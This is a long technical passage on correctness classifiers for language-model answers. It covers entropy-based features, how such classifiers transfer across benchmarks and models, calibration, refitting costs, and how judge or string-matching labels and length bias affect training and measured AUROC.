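A classifier can have a low error in this experiment without being able to predict which answers are correct. A classifier that gives every answer the same score, like classifier C in the first section, can estimate the accuracy perfectly. Mistakes on individual answers also cancel in the average when some scores are too high and others too low.

Total entropy reflects the length of a solution, and competition problems probably need longer solutions than elementary ones. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising hard benchmarks from the length of their solutions. This would help to estimate accuracy on each benchmark, but would be less useful for choosing between two solutions to problems of the same kind.

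Memoli Buffa and Del Corro did not report how well their transferred classifiers ranked individual answers on unseen benchmarks, but their other results show this for classifiers with a single feature. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores, so total entropy ranks a benchmark's answers the same way whichever questions the developer used to fit the curve. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.93 in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark for which they report it, and 0.60 in the other, Qwen3 8B on MATH. Transfer can change the order for classifiers with several features, and the published results don't show by how much.

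Anyone who needs the accuracy on just one new task can measure it directly. If the true accuracy is 0.5, labelling 25 randomly chosen answers gives an estimate that is off by about 0.08 on average, the same as the median error of the forest trained on the mixed pair. The classifier is more useful for monitoring many kinds of question, or questions that change every week, when you can't label new answers for each.

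### What variety buys

More labels from the same questions reduce random error in the classifier, but they can't show how much the relationship between score and accuracy differs on other tasks. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that among answers with a given score, the share that are correct varies from task to task with a standard deviation of τ. If a developer estimates that share from N labels spread evenly over B tasks, the typical error on a new task is about

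√(τ² × (1 + 1/B) + p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the average share of correct answers. Extra labels shrink only the last term. If τ is 0.10 and p is 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Labels with this score | Tasks | Typical error on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.142 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.106 |

Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 within one task barely reduces the error on a new task, while spreading 1,000 labels over four tasks reduces it by about a fifth. Without labels from the new task, the error cannot fall below 0.10, however many other tasks the developer adds.

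In *Entropy Sentinel*, most models' errors fell faster than this as the number of benchmarks grew. The formula covers only one score level, and a single benchmark may have too few correct or incorrect answers to show how accuracy changes with the score. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also did not hold the number of labels fixed, so some of the improvement may come from the extra labels.

A developer who can label only a fixed number of answers should therefore spread the labels over as many as possible of the kinds of question the classifier is likely to be used on, including easy and hard ones. To estimate how much worse the classifier does on a new kind of question, the developer can leave out one kind at a time, train on the rest and test on the one left out. The quality of this estimate depends on how varied the questions are. If none of them comes with a passage, for example, the test cannot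 reveal a collapse like the one on Natural Questions.

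## Does a classifier trained on one model work on another?

A classifier trained on one model's answers is usually worse at ranking another model's answers, and its estimates of the probability that an answer is correct can be badly wrong even when the ranking is still good. In direct tests, classifiers that use the words of an answer kept much of their advantage over untrained scores after a change of model, while a classifier that uses only token probabilities usually lost that advantage.

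### Why a score may not carry over

Typical entropy varies between models, so a mean of 0.5 bits may be ordinary for one and a sign of a wrong answer for another. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, can lower entropy by concentrating the model's probabilities on fewer tokens. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B described earlier, for example, assigned its wrong answers much higher probabilities than the base version did.

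The tokenizer also affects the features. Suppose two models each have an entropy of 1.2 bits when predicting the first token of a surname. The first model writes the surname as a single token, so its mean entropy over the name is 1.2 bits. The second uses three tokens, with 0.05 bits at each of the last two, so its mean is 0.43 bits. The maximum is the same for both models, and the totals are nearly equal.

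Total entropy grows with answer length. If two models have the same entropy per token, one that writes 400-token solutions will have about twice the total of one that writes 200-token solutions.

If the new model's accuracy differs from the old one's, the old classifier's scores will be off, even if correct answers have the same distribution of features in both models and so do incorrect answers. For example, if the old model is right 60% of the time and the new one 90%, an answer that the old classifier scores at 0.5 has an 86% chance of being correct. The new model may also make different kinds of error. If more of its mistakes have low entropy, adjusting the old classifier's scores won't identify them.

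### The right order with the wrong probabilities

Suppose a classifier for the old model uses only mean entropy h and estimates the probability that an answer is correct as σ(3 − 4h), which is perfectly calibrated for that model. Entropy separates the new model's correct and incorrect answers equally well, but it is 0.5 bits higher on every answer.

| True chance of being correct | Old model's mean entropy | New model's mean entropy | Old classifier's score for the new model |
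|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.73 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

If each row holds a quarter of the answers, the AUROC is 0.80 for both models. But the classifier's average score for the new model is only 0.24, while 57% of that model's answers are correct, and the ECE is 0.33. This wouldn't affect a reviewer who checks the lowest-scoring answers first, but a program that accepts only answers scored above 0.6 would reject every answer from the new model.

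Changing the constant from 3 to 5 corrects every score. If the new model's entropies were also more spread out, the slope would have to change too. A classifier with several features is harder to correct, because the new model may need a different weight on each feature, and changing a single slope and constant can't adjust the weights separately.

### Features that work for one model and fail for another

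The feature tables in *Entropy Sentinel* show how much the best weights can differ between models. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro measured how well each feature alone ranks the answers of nine models. These are the AUROCs for four of those models on MATH.

| Feature | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Ministral-3 3B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
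| 10th percentile of entropy | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Mean entropy | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Highest negative log-probability | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B belong to the same family, but the most informative feature is total entropy for Qwen3 4B and the 10th percentile for Qwen3 8B. On OlympiadBench, the 10th percentile is also best for Qwen3 8B, but the sum of the negative log-probabilities is best for Qwen3 4B, just ahead of total entropy. On GSM8K, total entropy is best for both. A classifier that learned from Qwen3 4B to rely on maximum entropy would do little better than guessing on Qwen3 8B's answers to MATH.

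The last row of the table shows a worse problem. Its feature is the highest negative log-probability in the answer, which is that of the least likely token. A very unlikely token suggests an error for Qwen3 4B but is more common in correct answers for Ministral-3 3B. If a classifier trained on one model were used on the other, this feature's weight would push the scores in the wrong direction.

A classifier with one feature avoids part of this risk, because its ranking of answers changes with the model only if the feature's relationship to correctness reverses. Total entropy, the most dependable single feature, is a reasonable choice for a developer who often switches models. The developer still has to adjust the conversion from entropy to probability for each model's typical answer length.

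These tables are only indirect evidence, because Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a separate classifier for each model and did not test any classifier on a different model.

### Eighteen transfers between three open models

Goldshtein and colleagues directly tested transfer between models with GURI, a detector that uses the candidate words, and LOS-Net, which uses only the probabilities. They trained each detector on one model's answers and applied it, without further training, to another model's answers to new questions from the same set. Three models and three question sets give 18 transfers. The table shows average AUROCs.

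| Questions | Best untrained score | LOS-Net, trained on another model | LOS-Net, trained on the same model | GURI, trained on another model | GURI, trained on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.768 | 0.678 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 0.559 | 0.546 | 0.664 | 0.681 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.605 | 0.774 | 0.717 | 0.807 |

LOS-Net beat the new model's untrained score in 7 of the 18 transfers, while GURI beat it in 17. In five transfers, GURI also did better than a LOS-Net trained on the new model. The first comparison slightly favours the untrained score, because Goldshtein and colleagues chose the best formula using labelled answers from the new model.

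GURI failed only when it was trained on Ministral's answers to HotpotQA and tested on Llama's, where its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. When trained on Llama's answers and tested on Ministral's, it reached 0.69. Goldshtein and colleagues confirmed that the word codes had loaded correctly but found no explanation for the failure. A developer could not have foreseen it without labelled answers from the new model.

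On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, LOS-Net and GURI both scored lower when the model changed than when the questions changed. LOS-Net averaged 0.58 after a change of model and 0.70 after a switch between the two question sets, while GURI averaged 0.70 and 0.73. On Natural Questions, which came with a passage, GURI scored lower after a change of questions (0.53) than after a change of model (0.68). When both the model and the questions changed, GURI averaged 0.62 between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, no better than the untrained score.

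GURI may transfer better because its word codes are the same for every model. Different models may also get the same kinds of question wrong, and the words help a detector recognise those questions.

Two details of the experiment may have made transfer harder than it would be in practice. Because every answer ran to 100 tokens, the detectors' input included whatever each model produced after it had finished answering. The rescaling of the log-probabilities, described earlier, can turn the same probability into different numbers for different models. If the mean log-probability over the vocabulary is −15 in one model and −20 in another, and the standard deviation is 2.5 in both, a token with a probability of 0.9 becomes 6.0 in the first model and 8.0 in the second.

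### Earlier tests of LOS-Net and LARS

When Bar-Shalom and colleagues changed the model instead of the questions, LOS-Net again needed further training on labelled answers to beat simple probability scores. With that training, it beat them in 15 of 18 transfers. The largest gain, about 0.27, was in the transfer from Llama-3-8B to Mistral-7B on film reviews.

LOS-Net transferred much better on a different task, detecting whether a book excerpt was in a model's training data. In 10 of 12 transfers, without further training, it beat every method that doesn't use a second model as a reference. The excerpts and labels in that task are the same for every model, whereas in correctness prediction a new model produces new answers with different mistakes. Part of the difficulty of transferring a correctness classifier therefore probably comes from the change in answers, and not only from the scale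 of the probabilities.

The most encouraging results are from Yaldiz and colleagues (2024), who tested LARS, a classifier that takes the question and answer as input along with the token probabilities. They trained it on each of five open models and tested it on the other four. In all 40 transfers, 20 on each of two question sets, LARS beat the best of three untrained scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer.

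| Questions | Best of the three untrained scores | LARS, trained on another model | LARS, trained on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.822 | 0.853 |
| NaturalQA | 0.684 | 0.750 | 0.794 |

After transfer, LARS kept about 70% of its lead over these scores on TriviaQA and 60% on NaturalQA. Untrained methods that compare several sampled answers sometimes performed better than these scores. For Llama3-8b on TriviaQA, one of them had an AUROC of 0.853, while LARS trained on other models averaged 0.83. Losses were smallest between closely related models. Transfers between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 lowered the AUROC by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.038 across all transfers. Transfer from Llama2-7b to the newer Llama3-8b lowered it by 0.038 on TriviaQA and 0.057 on NaturalQA.

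LARS can predict correctness fairly well from the text alone, so these results do not show that the information in token probabilities carries over from one model to another. None of these three studies reports calibration after a change of model or tests a small classifier on summary features such as WEPR.

### Having a second model read the answer

A developer can avoid the problem by using the same open model to compute the features, whichever model wrote the answer. This reading model receives the question and the finished answer, and the developer computes the features from its token probabilities. The features are then based on the same tokenizer and have the same scale for every target model. The method also works for services that do not reveal log-probabilities, and it takes only one pass through the text.

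These features measure how unlikely the answer is under the reading model, not how uncertain the target model was, so they can reveal confident errors. If the target model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia, its entropy is low, but a reading model that puts most of its probability on "Canberra" will give "Sydney" a low probability. But a correct, obscure name will also get a low probability if the reading model has not learned it. An unusual writing style can also lower token probabilities throughout an answer, so the classifier may still need recalibrating for each target model.

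The evidence on reading models is mixed. Quevedo and colleagues built their classifier entirely on a second model's probabilities, and their results depended heavily on the data. Liu and colleagues improved the ranking of LLaMA2-7B's answers to trivia questions by taking the features, including hidden activations, from Gemma-7B, but the same approach worsened the ranking for LLaMA3-8B.

A model's knowledge of the subject seems to matter more to how well it judges an answer than whether it generated that answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to judge their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions. Qwen, which scored higher on MMLU (72% compared with 66%), was the better judge of both models' answers. When neither judge had access to the answers, the two were about equally good at predicting which questions a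 model would get right. Neither had a clear advantage in judging itself. Xiao and colleagues also cite Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), who found that LLaMA models not trained for this task can predict whether GPT's answers are correct better than the probabilities GPT reports for them.

These experiments compare how well models judge finished text, so they do not show that a second model judges better than a classifier trained on the target model's own token probabilities.

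### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues trained a single predictor, the Generalized Correctness Model, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It is given a question, an answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer, but not that model's token probabilities. It is then asked whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes".

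They tested it on two models whose answers were not in the training data.

| New model | Predictor | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | The model's own yes-or-no judgement, untrained | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| | Trained on this model's answers | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| | Trained on eight other models' answers | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | The model's own yes-or-no judgement, untrained | 0.861 | 0.074 |
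| | Trained on this model's answers | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| | Trained on eight other models' answers | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The general predictor did at least as well as one trained on the new model, and its probabilities were well calibrated without any labels from that model. But it was trained on about 10,000 answers from each of eight models, while the predictor trained on the new model had 10,000 in total. The extra answers may explain why the general predictor did better on Phi-3-mini.

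To find out what the predictor learns, Xiao and colleagues trained one version on only the question, another on the question and the letter of the chosen option, and a full version on the whole response, which averaged 198 tokens. Accuracy rose with each increase in input.

- From the question alone, the general predictor was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model. This suggests that different models tend to get the same questions wrong, which may also help GURI to transfer.
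- Adding the chosen option raised the general predictor's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 4 for the single-model predictors. Here the predictor can use its own knowledge of the subject to judge whether the option is right.
- Adding the full response improved accuracy again. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to wording, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4".

The wording probably explains only part of the last gain. Responses to mathematics questions often included the working, so the predictor could also have detected calculation mistakes. Removing the name of the model that wrote the answer had little effect on ranking. In the version given only the chosen option, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847, though accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

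Changing the questions harmed the general predictor's calibration more than changing the model did. When Xiao and colleagues trained the predictor on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, about the same as for a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labelled answers, lowered the ECE to 0.031.

### Which models the tests cover

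All the transfer tests used open models, most of them small. Goldshtein and colleagues tested models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, Yaldiz and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion in their tests of predicting correctness. The largest model in any test on unseen models was Qwen3-32B. Goldshtein and colleagues also trained and tested detectors on GPT-4.1's answers, but did not transfer a detector to or from that model.

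None of these tests included a frontier system from 2026. Transfer to such systems is most doubtful for reading models, because a reader with 8 billion parameters may lack the knowledge to classify a frontier model's answers to hard questions correctly.

### Silent updates, temperature and prompts

A provider can change the model it serves under the same name, which may affect a classifier without the developer knowing. If the provider offers dated versions, requesting one reduces this risk until the provider withdraws that version.

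Developers can also watch for changes in the model by running a fixed set of questions every week. Suppose mean entropy varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.4 bits. With 300 questions, a shift of more than about 0.06 bits in the average is unlikely to be chance, and using the same questions each time makes the comparison more precise. This check needs no labels, but it can miss an update that changes accuracy without changing the entropies. If the questions have reference answers, developers can detect that change too by marking the new answers with a matching rule.

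Changes the developer makes can have similar effects. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro give the example of a prompt that asks for shorter solutions. This would lower total entropy and raise the classifier's scores, even if the model were no more accurate.

If a service reports probabilities from the raw logits, changing the temperature does not change the entropy at a step with the same preceding text, but it does change how likely the model is to draw each token. With raw probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of drawing the less likely token from 10% to 1.2%, so features based on the drawn tokens will shift more directly than entropy does. If the service instead reported probabilities after applying the temperature, the entropy at this step would fall from 0.47 to 0.10 bits. Moslonka and colleagues found almost no change in AUROC at a lower temperature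 for one model, but AUROC does not measure whether the classifier's probabilities stayed accurate.

### Refitting or retraining

If the old classifier still ranks the new model's answers well, the developer can keep its weights and refit only the slope and constant that turn its score into a probability. The first two rows of the table give the number of labels needed for a margin of ±0.08 around a probability of 0.8, assuming the bell-curve model used earlier and an AUROC of 0.80. The last row uses Riley and colleagues' criterion for limiting overfitting, so it is only roughly comparable with the first two.

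| What the developer fits | New model wrong 25% of the time | New model wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 110 | 360 |
| Slope and constant | 130 | 660 |
| A new classifier with 30 features | 1,140 | 4,180 |

Refitting the slope and constant takes about a sixth to a ninth of the labels that a new classifier needs. The saving is larger for networks that take the whole sequence as input, and developers trained those on 8,000 to 10,000 answers. Refitting only the constant saves few labels if the new model is often wrong.

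The developer can use the same labels to check whether refitting is enough. With 130 labelled answers, about 33 of them wrong, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.80 is about ±0.08. That is precise enough to detect a collapse like GURI's on HotpotQA, but not a loss of 0.04, the average for LARS. The developer should also compute the AUROC of mean entropy on these answers, because the old classifier's weights are worth keeping only if it does better.

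Even then, the old labels may still help train the new classifier. Xiao and colleagues tested their general predictor on models that were in its training data, and it ranked answers better than predictors trained on each model alone. Its AUROC was 0.890 compared with 0.857 for Llama3.1-8B, and 0.865 compared with 0.811 for Gemma-3-27B. But that predictor reads text, and combining labels from several models may help less when the classifier uses token probabilities, because their relationship to correctness can reverse between models. A developer can train one classifier on the new labels and another on both sets, then compare them on held-out answers from the new model.

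## Whose judgement does the classifier learn?

A correctness classifier predicts how its labeller would mark an answer. A score of 0.8 means the labeller would mark about 80% of such answers correct. This is the chance that the answer is right only if the labeller makes no mistakes. Good judging models agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other, but rules that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer often agree with people less. Random labelling mistakes make a classifier less accurate, and mistakes that follow a pattern can teach it to repeat them.

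### People and judging models

Researchers usually check a labeller by having people mark some of the same answers. Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are correct. If two labellers each mark a random 95% of answers correct, they agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

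Moslonka and colleagues trained WEPR on labels from the language model Gemma-3-12B. Fifteen students from their laboratory checked Gemma's judgements and agreed with 1,275 of 1,333 (95.7%, kappa 0.898). Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used Grok-4.1-fast to compare final answers to mathematics and science problems with reference answers, and a manual audit of 300 random cases found 97% agreement. The margins of error are about ±1 and ±2 percentage points respectively, so neither judge is clearly better.

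A judge with a similar agreement rate can still make mostly one kind of mistake. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained its detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini and found that the model's labels matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. GPT-5 mini marked 8.5% of the correct answers wrong, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased, but marked only 0.5% of the incorrect answers correct.

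People also make mistakes when they label answers. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), two people marked the same 300 answers with a kappa of 0.808, which means they disagreed on roughly one answer in ten. If they were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time. Their task was harder than the one in Moslonka and colleagues' check, because they also had to judge details that the reference answer did not cover.

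A judging model's labels can be wrong even when they agree with people's. If a reference answer is out of date, a person and a judging model that both use it will mark a correct answer as wrong, and the check will count this as agreement.

### String matching and word overlap

Goldshtein and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in GURI's string-matching rule, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference text:

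- The right words can rescue a wrong answer. If the reference is "Canberra", then "Sydney, not Canberra" counts as correct.
- A short reference can match part of another word. If the reference is "no", then "I don't know" counts as correct, because "know" contains "no".
- Any other refusal counts as an error, even if the model was right to refuse.
- The rule searched all 100 tokens that the open models had to write, so an answer counted as correct even if the reference appeared only after the model had finished answering.

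Two of the three question sets that Goldshtein and colleagues used also accepted only one wording of each answer. Goldshtein and colleagues did not measure how often their rule was wrong, but results for a similar rule give some idea. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers to factual questions and compared them with the labels from several automatic labellers.

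| Labeller | Kappa with the human ratings |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| All words of the reference appear in order | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L of at least 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L of at least 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 | 0 |

The rule in the third row is close to GURI's, although it matches whole words and allows other words between them.

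ROUGE-L measures word overlap. If the answer has n words, the reference has r words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has L words, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + r)

The six-word answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.29, against the reference "Canberra", so a threshold of 0.3 marks it wrong. At that threshold, every correct answer longer than five words fails if the reference is a single word. The wrong answer "Battle of Bosworth" passes, with a score of 0.67 against the reference "Battle of Hastings".

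The usual ROUGE-L thresholds did so badly for Santilli and colleagues because they asked the model for a complete sentence, and ROUGE-L works better on answers of a few words. Liu and colleagues trained their random forest on labels from a related overlap score, also with a threshold of 0.3, so the quality of those labels depends on answer length too.

### What counts as correct

A capable judge can give poor labels if its instructions set the wrong standard. Valjakka and colleagues compared a strict standard, which marks an answer wrong if it contains anything the reference does not support, with a looser one, which marks it wrong only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, which lies inland" is wrong under the strict standard but correct under the looser one.

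One person applied the second standard to 900 answers, 300 from each of three open models. Seven judging models then marked the same answers using prompts based on each standard. The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the human labels, measured by kappa, first for the strict prompt and then the other.

| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
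|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 marked only three of Mistral's 300 answers correct, while the person marked 147 correct. Claude Opus 4.7's marks changed little between the strict prompt and the better one, apparently because it did not apply the strict prompt so literally. The better prompt did not reliably help Llama-3-8B, which was too weak a judge. With that prompt, it missed 117 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers.

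The two prompts also differed in length and layout, so Valjakka and colleagues tested versions for GPT-5-mini that varied the marking standard separately from these. Changing the standard improved agreement, while changing the layout made no detectable difference. When they removed the extra details from answers and had the judge mark the answers again under the strict prompt, the share of correct answers marked wrong fell from 53% to 23%.

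Human labels also depend on the instructions raters receive. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to compare each answer with the reference and not to use their own knowledge, whereas Valjakka and colleagues' annotators could look facts up. If an answer names the right city but gives a false founding date, the first group could mark it correct, but the second would mark it wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how to score refusals. Goldshtein and colleagues usually count them as errors, *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers, and Li and colleagues exclude them. Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals. Its accuracy is 60% under the first rule, 80% under the second and 75% under the third. A calibrated classifier's average score will match the accuracy under whichever rule produced its labels.

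### Random mistakes

Suppose a labeller gives the wrong mark to a random fraction e of answers, whether they are correct or not. Among answers with a true chance p of being correct, the share it marks correct is

q = e + (1 − 2e) × p

A classifier trained on many such labels learns q instead of p. If e is 4.3%, the rate at which people disagreed with Gemma, the classifier learns 0.91 where the true probability is 0.95, and 0.09 where it is 0.05. The ideal ranking doesn't change, because q rises with p as long as e is below 0.5.

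If the test labels contain random mistakes too, the measured AUROC will be too low. Santilli and colleagues derive a formula for this, which simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b is the share marked incorrect that really are incorrect. The next table applies the formula to a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.80 and a labeller that is wrong 4.3% of the time.

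| Target model's error rate | Share of "incorrect" labels that are right | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 0.77 |
| 25% | 88% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 54% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.55 |

A better target model needs a more accurate labeller. When the model is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 50 errors. The labeller finds about 48 of them but also marks about 41 correct answers as wrong, so almost half of the answers it marks as wrong are correct.

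Random mistakes in the test labels reduce every score's margin over chance by the same factor. This doesn't favour one classifier over another, but it makes real differences between them harder to detect.

GPT-5 mini's mistakes, most of which were correct answers marked wrong, distort probabilities more. If they were otherwise random, the classifier would learn a true probability of 0.95 as 0.87 and could not score any answer above about 0.92. Recalibrating on a few hundred accurate labels would correct this. But the mistakes fell mainly on hedged and incomplete answers. A model may assign unusual probabilities to the words in such answers, so a classifier could learn to give those answers lower scores.

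CES ranks answers equally well when half of its labels are random flips. Villani and colleagues conclude that it can use labels from an imperfect judge with no real loss in performance. This doesn't follow for WEPR, because WEPR learns all its weights from its labels. Their experiment also didn't include labelling mistakes that follow a pattern.

### Mistakes that depend on length

Suppose a model gives 200 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones, half of each group long, and the labeller marks every long answer wrong.

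| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100, all marked correct | 100, all marked incorrect |
| Incorrect | 50, all marked incorrect | 50, all marked incorrect |

Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a score that ranks shorter answers higher has a true AUROC of 0.5. Measured against these labels, its AUROC is 0.875. A classifier trained on these labels will learn to score short answers higher, and adding more labels of the same kind will not correct this. The classifier will still appear to perform well if the same labeller labels the test set.

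Like total entropy, maximum entropy tends to rise with the length of the answer, because a longer answer has more chances to include an uncertain step.

Santilli and colleagues found this problem in real evaluations. They compared eight uncertainty scores on answers from four models to four question sets, using seven kinds of automatic labeller. An answer's length in tokens or characters did about as well as real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when they came from models used as judges. The absolute correlation with length was about 0.9 for the probability of the whole answer, 0.3 for perplexity and 0.1 for mean entropy. Word-overlap labels therefore made the whole-answer probability look better than it was.

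*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of labeller changes the AUROC. They generated answers with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then labelled them once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Each cell below gives perplexity's AUROC under the ROUGE-L labels, then under the judge's.

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
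|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.852 → 0.584 |
| SQuAD | 0.703 → 0.687 | 0.516 → 0.500 |
| TriviaQA | 0.733 → 0.789 | 0.843 → 0.627 |

Janiak and colleagues describe the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as 45.9%, but they divide by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure gives a fall of 31%. The lead over guessing, which scores 0.5, shrank by three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084. For Llama, the choice of labeller made little difference on two of the question sets, and on TriviaQA perplexity scored better when the judge labelled the answers.

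Janiak and colleagues had three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open to find out which labeller to trust. The people's agreement score was 0.723 with the judge and 0.142 with ROUGE-L. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong, the people marked only 40% wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

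They also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. With four repetitions, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length can also be a real sign of error. When Janiak and colleagues showed the models five example answers before each question and used the judge's labels, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral, compared with 0.64 for perplexity. For Llama, length had 0.67 and perplexity 0.78. A classifier may therefore be right to use length, but checking this requires a labeller unaffected by length.

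Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's labels largely avoid length bias, because their judge was given the question, the reference and the final answer, but not the working, whose length could have affected its verdict. The strong results for total entropy on mathematics therefore probably do not come from such a bias in the labels.

### Training on one labeller and testing on another

No published experiment seems to have trained a classifier on token probabilities with one labeller's marks and measured its AUROC against another's. Santilli and colleagues came closest, but they used hidden activations. They trained one logistic regression on ROUGE-L labels and another on labels from Qwen2.5-72B, then measured how strongly each one's scores correlated with answer length and with both kinds of label.

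| Correlation with | Trained on ROUGE-L labels | Trained on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L labels, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The judge's labels | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two classifiers used the same activations, but their scores correlated at only 0.1 with each other. The one trained on ROUGE-L had mostly learned to recognise short answers. If the judge marked half of the answers correct, a correlation of 0.1 with its labels would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56, and a correlation of 0.4 to about 0.73.

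If a classifier is trained on one judge's labels and tested on another's, its performance would probably drop less when both judges are good, because their labels differ less. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* tests its detectors with a second judging model.

The evidence for WEPR is only indirect. Moslonka and colleagues trained it on Gemma's labels, then asked people whether its scores for 312 sentences were acceptable. The majority accepted the scores for 78% of the sentences. This suggests the scores made sense to people, but the raters neither marked the sentences as correct or incorrect nor rated plain entropy for comparison.

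A developer can run the missing test by having people mark only 100 to 200 answers that the judge has also marked, then computing the classifier's AUROC against each set of labels. If the two AUROCs are similar, refitting the slope and constant on the human labels may be enough. If the AUROC is much lower against the human labels, the classifier has probably learned something specific to the judge that recalibration can't remove.

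### More answers or second opinions

A developer who can pay for a fixed number of judgements can label many answers once or fewer answers several times. The table gives estimates, from the bell-curve model in earlier sections, of how many judgements would train a classifier as well as 1,000 perfectly labelled answers. The estimates assume that each judgement has a 4.3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

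| Strategy | Model wrong 25% of the time | Model wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement per answer | 1,260 | 2,040 |
| Three per answer, majority decides | 3,090 | 3,350 |
| One per answer, with second opinions on answers marked incorrect | 1,420 | 1,280 |

In the last row, a third judgement settles any disagreement between the first two.

Labelling every answer three times is the worst choice in both columns, and it is still worse than labelling each answer once even if 20% of judgements are wrong. Repeated judgements only reduce errors in labels the developer already has, whereas new answers add information about both the features and the labels.

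Getting second opinions only on answers marked incorrect works well when the model is rarely wrong. With 1,000 answers and a 5% error rate, about 89 answers are marked incorrect in the first round, 41 of them by mistake. Checking those 89 takes about 130 more judgements and leaves only three or four correct answers marked incorrect. When the model is wrong 25% of the time, there are more answers to check and a smaller share of them need correcting, so labelling new answers is a better use of extra judgements.

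Second opinions are more valuable in the test set than in the training set. Random mistakes in training labels matter less as the number of labels grows, but mistakes in test labels bias the measured AUROC no matter how large the test set is. In the earlier example, with a model that gives wrong answers 5% of the time, targeted second opinions would raise the measured AUROC from 0.66 to 0.78, close to the true 0.80.

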